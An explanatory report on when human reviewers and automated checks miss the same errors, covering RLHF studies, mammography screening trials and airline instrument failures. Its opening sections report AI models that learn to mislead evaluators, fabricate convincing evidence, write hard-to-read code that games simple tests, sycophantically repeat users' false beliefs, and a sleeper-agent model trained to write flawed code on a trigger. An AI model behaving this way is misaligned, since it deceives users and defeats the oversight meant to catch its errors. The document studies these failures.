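*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence of learned persuasion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

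Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because the students mostly checked programs with simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
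| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The miss rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift toward harder problems can't explain the increase. The model's correctness barely changed, so people missed more errors overall. Passive selection alone would not produce that increase.

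The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Before training, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote.

### What the failed replication changed

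*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that the original paper's training had serious flaws. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could score higher only by sounding better.

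Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human evaluations or the other two setups, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

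Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that raters with limited time can't check a long source either.

The human evaluators did have the stories, so they really did miss more errors after training. The experiment is still evidence of what can happen when training rewards plausibility and can't reward truth. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes people miss more errors on questions the model can answer and the raters can check. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites the experiment as real-world confirmation of its theory, so that confirmation is weaker too.

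*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives separate evidence that approval training can weaken the link between what a model claims and what it has reason to believe. RLHF increased deceptive claims more when the assistant had no information about a feature than when it had been told something negative about it. This measure covers what the assistant claimed, but not whether a reviewer would have caught it.

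### When the assistant agrees with the reviewer

Training on human approval can also make a model sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. The reviewer's mistake then leads the AI to make the same one, which is the reverse of automation bias.

Suppose a user and an assistant are each wrong on 10% of questions, independently of each other, so both are wrong on 1%. Now suppose the user states an opinion each time, and the assistant repeats it 30% of the time and otherwise answers as before. The assistant is still wrong on 10% of questions, because the user's opinions are as accurate as its own answers, but both are now wrong on 3.7% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%). The coincident-failure ratio has risen from 1 to 3.7 with no change in either party's accuracy, so a test that never mentions the user's opinion would not detect the problem.

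In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions about how readily to agree with users. A test using only neutral knowledge questions would have missed the effect, because all versions scored between 53% and 54% on them. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 82% for a version told to put accuracy first, 60% for the model without special instructions, and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

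Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the model without special instructions. Training on such ratings could favor a less accurate assistant. But Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement.

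Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes agreement more common. Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, let r be the answer's reward, and let β measure how strongly training favors high rewards. In an idealized version of RLHF,

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

where the covariance and the average are over the answers that the model gives before training. Sycophancy increases if the covariance is positive. When β is small, this means that agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with, the covariance is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

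For each question in which a user expressed a false belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. A shared misconception would matter more for independent review, since the model would learn the raters' mistakes and reviewers similar to them would approve those mistakes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but have not tested this.

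Sycophancy has appeared in deployed systems too. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), models sided with the user in 51% of the personal disputes where human consensus was against them. In those cases, an outside reader would have been a better check than the user.

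Users may not notice an assistant's sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugged machine learning programs with a highly sycophantic assistant. It reinforced their misconceptions and they performed poorly, but most reported no signs of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a rational user is likely to become more confident in a wrong hypothesis after receiving examples chosen to fit it.

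### Evidence of deliberate deception

Deliberate deception could make human and AI failures as correlated as possible. An AI that could predict what its reviewer overlooks could take harmful actions only in those cases, and the reviewer would miss all of them. The reviewer might still catch errors planted as a test, so such tests might not reveal the problem.

Researchers have created models that mislead on purpose, such as a "sleeper agent" trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had distinguished the sleeper agent's flawed programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tested it on the wrong outputs of their own approval-trained model, it did little better than chance. The approval-trained model may not have internally represented its answers as false, or the detector may not work on other models. Either way,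 the result doesn't show that approval training produced deliberate deception. *Machine Bullshit* doesn't show this either, since a model can be indifferent to the truth without trying to hide it.

### Is there a floor under human supervision?

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) argues in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* that larger models and more data can't remove every error that human supervision leaves. The main theorem's two central assumptions are that everything the model learns about the right answer comes through human signals, such as ratings or labels, and that the model that best fits those signals is not the most accurate one available. If training finds that best fit, some avoidable error remains however much data there is.

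The second assumption already implies most of this conclusion, so the theory is more useful for explaining what might lower the floor. Another model's ratings can average out random human mistakes, but they may keep systematic ones if that model learned from the same kind of human data. Running a program or looking up a fact can add information that the raters lacked.

The accompanying experiments don't establish that a floor exists. In one, a scoring system based only on human signals chose the correct one of two mathematics solutions 69.6% of the time, and adding a correctness signal with equal weight raised this to 98.3%. But that signal came from the answer key, so it was bound to help. In another, small reward models trained on real human preferences chose the preferred answer less than half the time, worse than guessing. Their accuracy was still rising with more data, so they had not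 reached a floor.

### Training against other checks

Training against outcomes that a computer can verify may remove errors whether or not people notice them. If it removed nine tenths of both the obvious and the subtle errors in the worked example, errors would fall from 10% to 1% and escapes from 5% to 0.5%. The reviewer's miss rate would stay at 50%. Wen and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded true correctness. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

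However, the check has to cover the errors that people miss. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task was also automatic, but it used only two simple tests, much like the students' own, so it missed the same kinds of errors they did.

AI critics can extend the checking to work that has no answer key. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) trained AI systems to find errors in mathematical proofs. One version rejected 62% to 90% of invalid proofs, depending on the test set, and about 5% of valid ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers caught over 99% of planted errors, even when the work came with a self-congratulatory account of how it had been checked. The evidence against the work was always visible to the overseers, so the result doesn't show that they would catch a concealed error.

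Fox and colleagues cite a study in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI-written clinical notes, while clinicians flagged errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have caught errors that the clinicians missed, raised false alarms, or both.

Some errors escape many AI critics as well. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), models from three families repeatedly read 110 defective pieces of code, and 57 went unflagged. Using six families and more readings reduced that number to 32. For 44 of the original 57, two raters, one of them GPT-6 Astra, agreed that the written specification didn't determine the correct result. A person with the same specification couldn't have worked it out either.

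Training against an AI critic also leaves the errors that the critic misses. A human reviewer who misses different errors could catch many of these, but omissions may survive both checks because people often miss them too. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, a single AI critic caught planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

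## What has mammography screening shown about computer and human readers?

In breast-cancer screening, unlike in most fields where people check a computer's work, many errors that everyone missed are eventually discovered. A tumour that nobody notices on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, may later cause a lump or show up at the next screening. If doctors diagnose it after a clear result but before the next scheduled screening, they call it an interval cancer. Researchers can then go back to the old images and count the cancers missed by the computer, by the human readers, and by both.

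### Double reading and the computer's three roles

Most European programmes use double reading, in which two people examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader can often see what the first decided. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covered five British services, only one of which blinded second readers to the first reader's decision. If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where typically two readers re-examine the images and decide together. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

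Blinding prevents one reader from influencing the other, but both may still miss a tumour that is hard to see. If a case goes to arbitration, a reader who spots a cancer protects the woman only if the arbitrators agree with that reader.

A computer can enter this process in three ways, according to the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*:

- It can mark suspicious areas for the human readers, who may then miss a cancer because the computer did not mark it.
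- It can replace the second reader. If the first reader never sees its output, only shared difficulty can correlate their misses before arbitration.
- It can triage mammograms, so that its score determines how many people look at each one. An error by the computer may then remove a human check altogether.

### The first generation of computer marks

Computer-aided detection (CAD), on sale since 1998, took the first of these roles. Readers were supposed to examine the images first, then check the software's marks for anything they had overlooked. In one study, the leading product placed an average of about two marks on each woman's mammograms, most of them on harmless tissue.

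Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, tested how readers performed when computer-aided detection (CAD) software failed to mark a cancer. They assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers examined the mammograms with the software's marks and recalled surprisingly few of the women with cancer, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same mammograms without marks. The table shows how often each group recalled the women with cancer.

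| What the software did | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 women) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 women) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 women) | 21% | 46% |

Readers without the software's marks had their largest advantage, 25 percentage points, on the cancers where the software marked nothing. But they also did 9 points better on the cancers that the software had marked correctly. That difference could be chance, or it could mean that they were better readers or more willing to recall patients, since the researchers had not assigned readers to the groups at random. Subtracting those 9 points leaves about 16 that the missing marks might explain.

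Some cancers are hard for both the software and people to detect, and this explains more of the correlation than the software's influence on readers does. Readers who didn't see the software's marks missed 10% of the cancers it had caught and 43% of those it had missed. That 33-point gap can't come from the software's influence. Among readers who saw the marks, the gap was 42 points. Experienced readers later judged six of the cancers to be probably undetectable on the images. Excluding those six, readers who saw the marks still recalled only 33% of the cancers the software had missed, compared with 54% for readers who didn't.

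Readers may have searched less carefully, and they may also have treated the lack of a mark as a reason to dismiss something ambiguous they had noticed. *Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, suggests another possibility, that readers who know the computer's opinion is coming may set a higher bar for recalling a woman at first, expecting a mark to change their minds if necessary. If no mark appears, they miss the cancer even though they followed the instructions and never reversed a decision.

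The chapter also describes an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which the same seven radiologists read mammograms under several conditions, which avoids the problem of comparing different readers. The experiment deliberately varied the accuracy of the marks. When the marks were less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in the unmarked areas.

### Help for weaker readers, harm for stronger ones

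An earlier British trial had found no significant average effect of CAD. Fifty readers had each examined mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, once with the software and once without. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the data and found opposite effects for different readers and cancers. With CAD, the 44 less accurate readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most accurate readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

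The second result is based on only about 90 pairs of readings, and the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the data. Readers selected for high scores without CAD might have scored lower the next time anyway, although Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the fall.

In their data, CAD and the readers also both did worse on the harder cancers. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. The less accurate readers, working without it, recalled 90% of the easier cancers and 29% of the harder ones. If this difference in difficulty were the only link between their misses, the software and one of these readers would both miss about 14% of the cancers, compared with 8% if their failures were independent. That is a coincident-failure ratio of 1.8, before counting any influence the software has on the reader. The ratio for the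 six best readers is about the same.

Two large American studies found little benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD) in routine practice. Fenton and colleagues (2007) reviewed decisions on more than 200,000 women at 43 centres. According to Alberdi and colleagues' chapter, CAD led to more recalls and biopsies without a matching rise in the share of cancers detected. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) covered more than 320,000 women. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways detected 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it.

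Neither study assigned women to CAD at random, so differences between clinics or patients may have affected the results. Their overall figures also can't show whether CAD helped with the cancers it marked and did harm with the ones it missed.

### Newer AI and wrong suggestions

These results come from old software. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system that placed an average of 0.12 false marks per healthy woman. An earlier British study of CAD counted 1.59 per woman. Fewer false marks make each mark more informative, but they also give readers more reason to trust the software even when it is wrong.

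Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied such trust in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the simulation with 27 radiologists mentioned earlier. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category of suspicion after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. They chose the right category this often:

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
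| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

A test with only correct suggestions would have found the three groups almost equally accurate. With wrong suggestions, even the most experienced group was right less than half the time. As in the later study with shifted recommendations, the experimenters, rather than a real AI, produced the errors.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial was the first randomized trial of AI in mammography screening. It assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to screening with an AI that combined triage and marks. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported group's screening worked:

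1. The software gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women at each level.
2. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.
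4. For the 1% of women with the highest scores, the instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines these with the earlier counts. The numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
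|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, and they correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it.

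AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years, and some might never have. The standard group probably also had cancers that nobody had found yet, so its 73.8% overstates the share of its tumours that screening caught.

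These results are good evidence for the workflow as a whole, but they do not show that the AI and the radiologists failed independently. There are reasons to expect their errors to be correlated. If the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the images, and that radiologist has a reason to expect nothing there.

A workflow can improve even if its misses become more correlated. Suppose two radiologists each miss 30% of cancers, with 20% missed by both. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 9%, so the coincident-failure ratio is 2.2. Now suppose an AI that misses 18% replaces one of them, and 15% of cancers are missed by both the AI and the remaining radiologist. Independence would predict 5.4%, so the ratio rises to 2.8. The remaining radiologist catches only a sixth of the AI's misses, compared with a third of the other radiologist's. Yet the programme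 misses a quarter fewer cancers, because the AI misses fewer than the radiologist it replaced.

The same ambiguity affects results from routine programmes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, and false alarms fell. Neither comparison shows how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught.

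### Counting what both readers miss

Measuring whether radiologists and AI find the same mammograms difficult requires them to read separately. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists, who could now see the AI's output, discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman.

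This process found 269 cancers. At least one of the two radiologists had flagged 250 of them, and the AI had flagged 246. The first radiologist and the AI together had flagged 261, slightly more than the two radiologists. The AI caught 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and the first radiologist caught 15 of the 23 that the AI missed.

The 269 cancers exclude any that all three readers missed, because only women whose mammograms at least one reader had flagged could have further tests. The results may therefore overstate how good a check this radiologist is on the AI.

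The published numbers allow an estimate of how many cancers all three readers would have missed if the AI's failures were independent of the radiologists'. The AI flagged 227 of the 250 cancers that the radiologists flagged, or 91%. Under independence, it would also have flagged about 91% of the cancers they missed. It flagged 19 of those, so the radiologists would have missed about 21 in total, and the AI would have missed only about two of them.

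Two is implausibly few. At the rate in MASAI's AI-supported group, 55,581 women would have about 86 interval cancers. Many of these would have been invisible at screening or would have grown afterwards. But in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 37. The same proportion of 86 is about 27. Signs are easier to see in hindsight, and the women in the three studies differed, but 27 is so far above two that the misses were probably correlated.

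### A table of joint misses

Kelly and colleagues' study includes cancers that every reader missed. They ran Google's AI on old mammograms from 115,973 British women and used medical records to identify cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months. There were 2,001, of which 336 were interval cancers and 789 came to light at the next screening. The original radiologists had never seen the AI's output, so it could not have influenced them. The published detection rates imply approximately these counts:

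| | AI flagged | AI missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader flagged | 770 | 100 | 870 |
| First reader missed | 310 | 820 | 1,130 |
| Total | 1,080 | 920 | 2,000 |

If the first reader and the AI had failed independently, they would have missed about 520 of the same cancers. They both missed about 820, or 1.6 times as many. With miss rates this high, the ratio can't exceed 1.8. The first reader flagged 44% of all the cancers but only 11% of those the AI missed.

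Some of the 820 cancers were too small to see at the time, or did not yet exist, so no reader could have caught them. By the same reasoning as for the Stockholm study, if misses of visible cancers were independent, both would have missed only about 40 of them. Invisible cancers could therefore explain the whole correlation only if they made up the other 780. If even a tenth of the 820 were visible, there would be twice as many joint misses of visible cancers as independence predicts. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers, radiologists classified 18 as overlooked or as having shown significant early signs. That study used a newer type of scan, but its results make it hard to believe that 780 of the 820 were invisible.

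The table also shows that the AI flagged 27% of the cancers the first reader missed, while the first reader flagged 11% of the cancers the AI missed. The second reader flagged about 120 of the first reader's misses, and the AI flagged 310. The AI was therefore a better check on a radiologist than another radiologist was, but this doesn't make the radiologist a good check on the AI. The AI was more accurate and flagged more women overall, and in four of the five services the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

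People did catch some cancers that the AI missed, and these may tend to be small. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those people missed. If larger studies confirm this, a screening programme could ask its radiologists to look especially for small tumours.

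### When the second reader sees the first reader's marks

In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI and the radiologists could make the same errors only because both found the same images difficult. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), the first reader could also influence the final decision. Either an AI or one of five radiologists first marked suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women. Four other radiologists saw these marks and made the final decision for each breast.

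In 368 readings of breasts with cancer, the first reader missed the cancer 52 times, and the second reader also missed it in 32 of those readings (62%). When the first reader found the cancer, the second reader rejected the finding in only 13 of 316 readings (4%). If the two readers' misses were independent, both would have missed the cancer in about six readings, so the observed number was 5.0 times the expected number.

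This count combines AI and human first readers, and the second readers did not also read the images without marks, so the data cannot show how much of the ratio comes from influence. The ratio is also not directly comparable with Kelly and colleagues' 1.6, because the readers here missed far fewer cancers, which makes a higher ratio possible.

Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers were more sceptical of the AI. The odds that they would correct an error were about twice as high if the AI had made it. Revealing whether the first reader was a person or an AI also raised the share of errors corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But the extra corrections of AI errors were mainly of false alarms. These are easier to correct than missed cancers because the reader can recheck a marked area instead of searching where there is no mark.

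### What arbitration does with a disagreement

If the AI spots a cancer that the first reader missed, the disagreement goes to arbitration. Warren and colleagues tested this step with mammograms from 45,602 of the women in Kelly and colleagues' study. They had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases as they would in practice.

Among the women, 136 later had interval cancers. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 44 of these, compared with 21 flagged by two human readers. After arbitration, only 12 and 8 remained flagged. Across all cancers, the first reader and AI ended up catching 49.2% and the two human readers 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI had detected signs of cancer that people had missed, but the human arbitrators then dismissed most of its warnings.

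The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, often with good reason. The researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of these women, and in 36 cases the AI had marked the wrong place. Arbitrators who examined the marked area in those cases would have found no cancer there. The count of 310 cancers flagged by the AI and missed by the first reader therefore overstates the AI's performance.

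In another 24 cases, however, the AI had correctly marked the cancer and nothing else. Many arbitrators said that comparison with the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, had affected their decisions. The earlier images gave arbitrators independent information, which could help them reject false alarms but could also lead them to dismiss a cancer that had changed little.

The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for every correct recall they rejected. Accepting every warning would have caught more cancers but sent thousands of healthy women for further tests. An independent check may therefore catch an error without preventing harm if the people making the final decision can't tell its correct warnings from its false ones.

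### Data that would separate the causes

To measure joint misses properly, a screening study needs to record the AI's score, the location of its marks, and each reader's decision before that reader sees anyone else's. It also needs several years of follow-up and an expert review of whether each missed cancer was visible. Recording the arbitrators' decisions would show how many flagged cancers they dismissed.

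MASAI's researchers could obtain much of this from images they already have. They did not run the AI on the standard group's mammograms, which radiologists read without AI scores. Running it now would show how often those radiologists missed the same cancers as the AI when it could not influence them. If radiologists in the AI-supported group missed a larger share of the low-scoring cancers than individual radiologists in the standard group did, that would be evidence that the AI influenced them.

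The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* (2026) reports that a larger British trial, called EDITH, will soon begin recruiting. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that it will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second reader. Kelly and colleagues assumed three interval cancers per 1,000 women when a British service lacked its own figures. At that rate, about 2,100 of the trial's participants would have interval cancers. That would be enough to measure, for each common type of tumour, how often a radiologist catches what the AI misses, provided that the sites record the two readings separately.

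## Why do pilots' cross-checks fail when instruments share a faulty source?

Two radiologists who read a mammogram separately still look at the same image. Airline pilots have more independence, because the captain's and first officer's displays each have their own sensors. If the two displays disagree, the pilots can check a standby instrument with a third set. This protects them well against a single bad sensor unless something else connects the readings, as happened in several fatal accidents.

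### What feeds each display

An aircraft measures its airspeed by comparing two pressures. A forward-facing pitot tube measures the pressure of the oncoming air, while static ports, small holes flush with the fuselage, measure the pressure of the surrounding air. The larger the difference, the higher the airspeed. The altimeter uses only the static ports, since air pressure falls with height.

The Boeing 757 has three airspeed indicators, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1996). The captain's and first officer's indicators each have their own pitot tube, static ports and computer. The standby indicator works directly from a third tube and its own ports. A pilot who distrusts one display can switch to data from the other pilot's computer.

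Some instruments don't depend on air pressure. Inertial sensors measure speed over the ground. Small vanes measure the angle at which the air meets the wing, and they trigger the stick shaker, a stall warning that shakes the control column when the wing is about to lose lift. A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground.

The autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls the engines, also rely on these sensors. When the autopilot uses the captain's airspeed reading, pilots therefore can't use the autopilot to check that reading.

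### Birgenair 301

On 6 February 1996, a Birgenair 757 crashed into the sea five minutes after leaving Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic, killing all 189 people on board. Something, probably a wasp's nest, had blocked the captain's pitot tube, according to *Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident.

A blocked tube traps air at ground-level pressure. As the aircraft climbs, the pressure at the static ports falls, so the indicated airspeed rises no matter how fast the aircraft is flying. In standard conditions, a tube blocked at sea level would give a reading of about 357 knots at 6,688 feet. The flight recorder recorded an indicated airspeed of 352 knots at that altitude, when the aircraft's ground speed was 199 knots.

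The captain noticed during takeoff that his indicator wasn't working, but he continued and had the first officer call out the speeds. Soon after takeoff the indicator seemed to recover. The captain then turned on the autopilot, which used the same blocked tube, and it kept raising the nose to reduce a speed that wasn't actually too high. An overspeed warning followed, also based on the captain's air data. The display, the warning and the autopilot were consistent because they had the same source.

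The first officer reported that his indicator showed 200 knots and falling, which was correct. The captain replied, "Both of them are wrong, what can we do?" They agreed that the standby indicator was right, but JIAA's *Final Aviation Accident Report Birgenair Flight ALW-301*, the official Dominican report, notes that nobody suggested comparing all three indicators or switching the captain's display to the other source. When the stick shaker started, the crew did not perform the standard stall recovery. Investigators who repeated the flight in a simulator found that it could have worked.

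The aircraft had detected the disagreement. According to the NTSB, one of the aircraft's computers displayed the messages "RUDDER RATIO" and "MACH/SPD TRIM" if the two pilots' airspeed readings differed by 10 knots for five seconds. But the manual did not explain that the two messages together meant an airspeed fault, and it listed the second as requiring no action. Some other airliners already displayed a plain caution about airspeed.

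### Aeroperú 603

Eight months later, an Aeroperú 757 took off from Lima at night with tape over some of its static ports. The NTSB (1996) reports that the tape covered all three ports on the left side. Maintenance workers had applied it before polishing the fuselage, and neither they nor the captain, who inspected the aircraft, noticed it was still there.

Ladkin (1996), a computer scientist who analysed the accident as the evidence emerged, explains that each of the three separate systems connects a port on the left to one on the right through an open tube. Blocking the left side therefore degrades all three, including the standby. The copilot noticed within seconds of takeoff that every altimeter had stuck, but the readings later began to move and looked more plausible. In the cockpit transcript that Albright, an aviation writer, reproduces, the copilot is at one point reassured because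 all three speed indicators agree.

The crew also repeatedly asked the air traffic controller for their altitude and speed. The controller's speed reading came from radar, which tracked the aircraft's movement over the ground. But the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transponder, a radio that transmitted the reading from the faulty system. The controller could therefore check their speed independently, but asking about altitude only checked the faulty system against itself, as Schwartz did with ChatGPT when he asked it whether its cases were real.

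The ground proximity warning, which did not depend on the static ports, sounded "too low, terrain" 22 times in 45 seconds. The controller told the crew that they were at about 10,000 feet. According to *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the official report, the captain thought the warnings were false because they contradicted the altimeter, which the controller had confirmed several times. The copilot asked for the altitude again, and the controller said 9,700 feet. The aircraft hit the sea 39 seconds later, and all 70 people on board died.

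The two accidents corrupted different parts of the cockpit:

| Information | Source | Birgenair 301 | Aeroperú 603 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain's airspeed | Captain's tube and ports | Wrong | Wrong |
| First officer's airspeed | First officer's tube and ports | Right | Wrong |
| Standby airspeed | Third tube and ports | Right | Wrong |
| Altimeters | Static ports | Right | Wrong |
| Overspeed warning | Air data computers | Wrong | Wrong |
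| Stall warning | Angle-of-attack vanes | Right | Right |
| Speed over the ground | Inertial sensors or the controller's radar | Right | Right |

Birgenair's pilots had two working airspeed indicators and could have found the faulty one by comparing all three. Comparing airspeed indicators could not help Aeroperú's pilots, who needed a different kind of instrument. They had several, including radio altimeters that worked throughout. The official report, quoted in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996*, criticizes the captain for not using them and the copilot for not pressing his doubts harder.

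### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine people. Its left radio altimeter had given a height of −8 feet while the aircraft was still in the air, and the captain's display showed this figure. The first officer was flying, and both his display and the autopilot he was using had the correct height from the right altimeter.

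The autothrottle used the left altimeter. It would have switched to the right one if the left system had registered a fault, but that system classed the reading of −8 feet as valid, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The autothrottle therefore cut the engines to idle, as it normally would just before touchdown. Meanwhile, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its path to the runway, and the speed fell.

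Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch board, found that during the descent the crew discussed a problem with the left altimeter. They probably believed that using the right autopilot isolated them from it. Nothing in Boeing's manuals or training indicated to pilots that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter whichever autopilot was on.

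For 70 seconds, the error had no visible effect, because the pilots wanted the aircraft to slow down and descend. The display showed "RETARD", as it also did during a normal descent. Then the speed dropped below the 144 knots they had selected, and for about 30 seconds, while they finished the landing checklist, none of the three pilots reacted. The stick shaker started at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back. By the time the crew applied full power, the aircraft was too low to recover.

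Unlike in the 1996 accidents, both main airspeed displays were correct. The Dutch Safety Board blames both the altimeter and the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch. Dekker puts more weight on how hard the failure was to notice, since the pilots had to detect that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down. He criticizes Boeing for in effect telling crews after the accident to watch the automation more closely, because a single fault could still start the same sequence.

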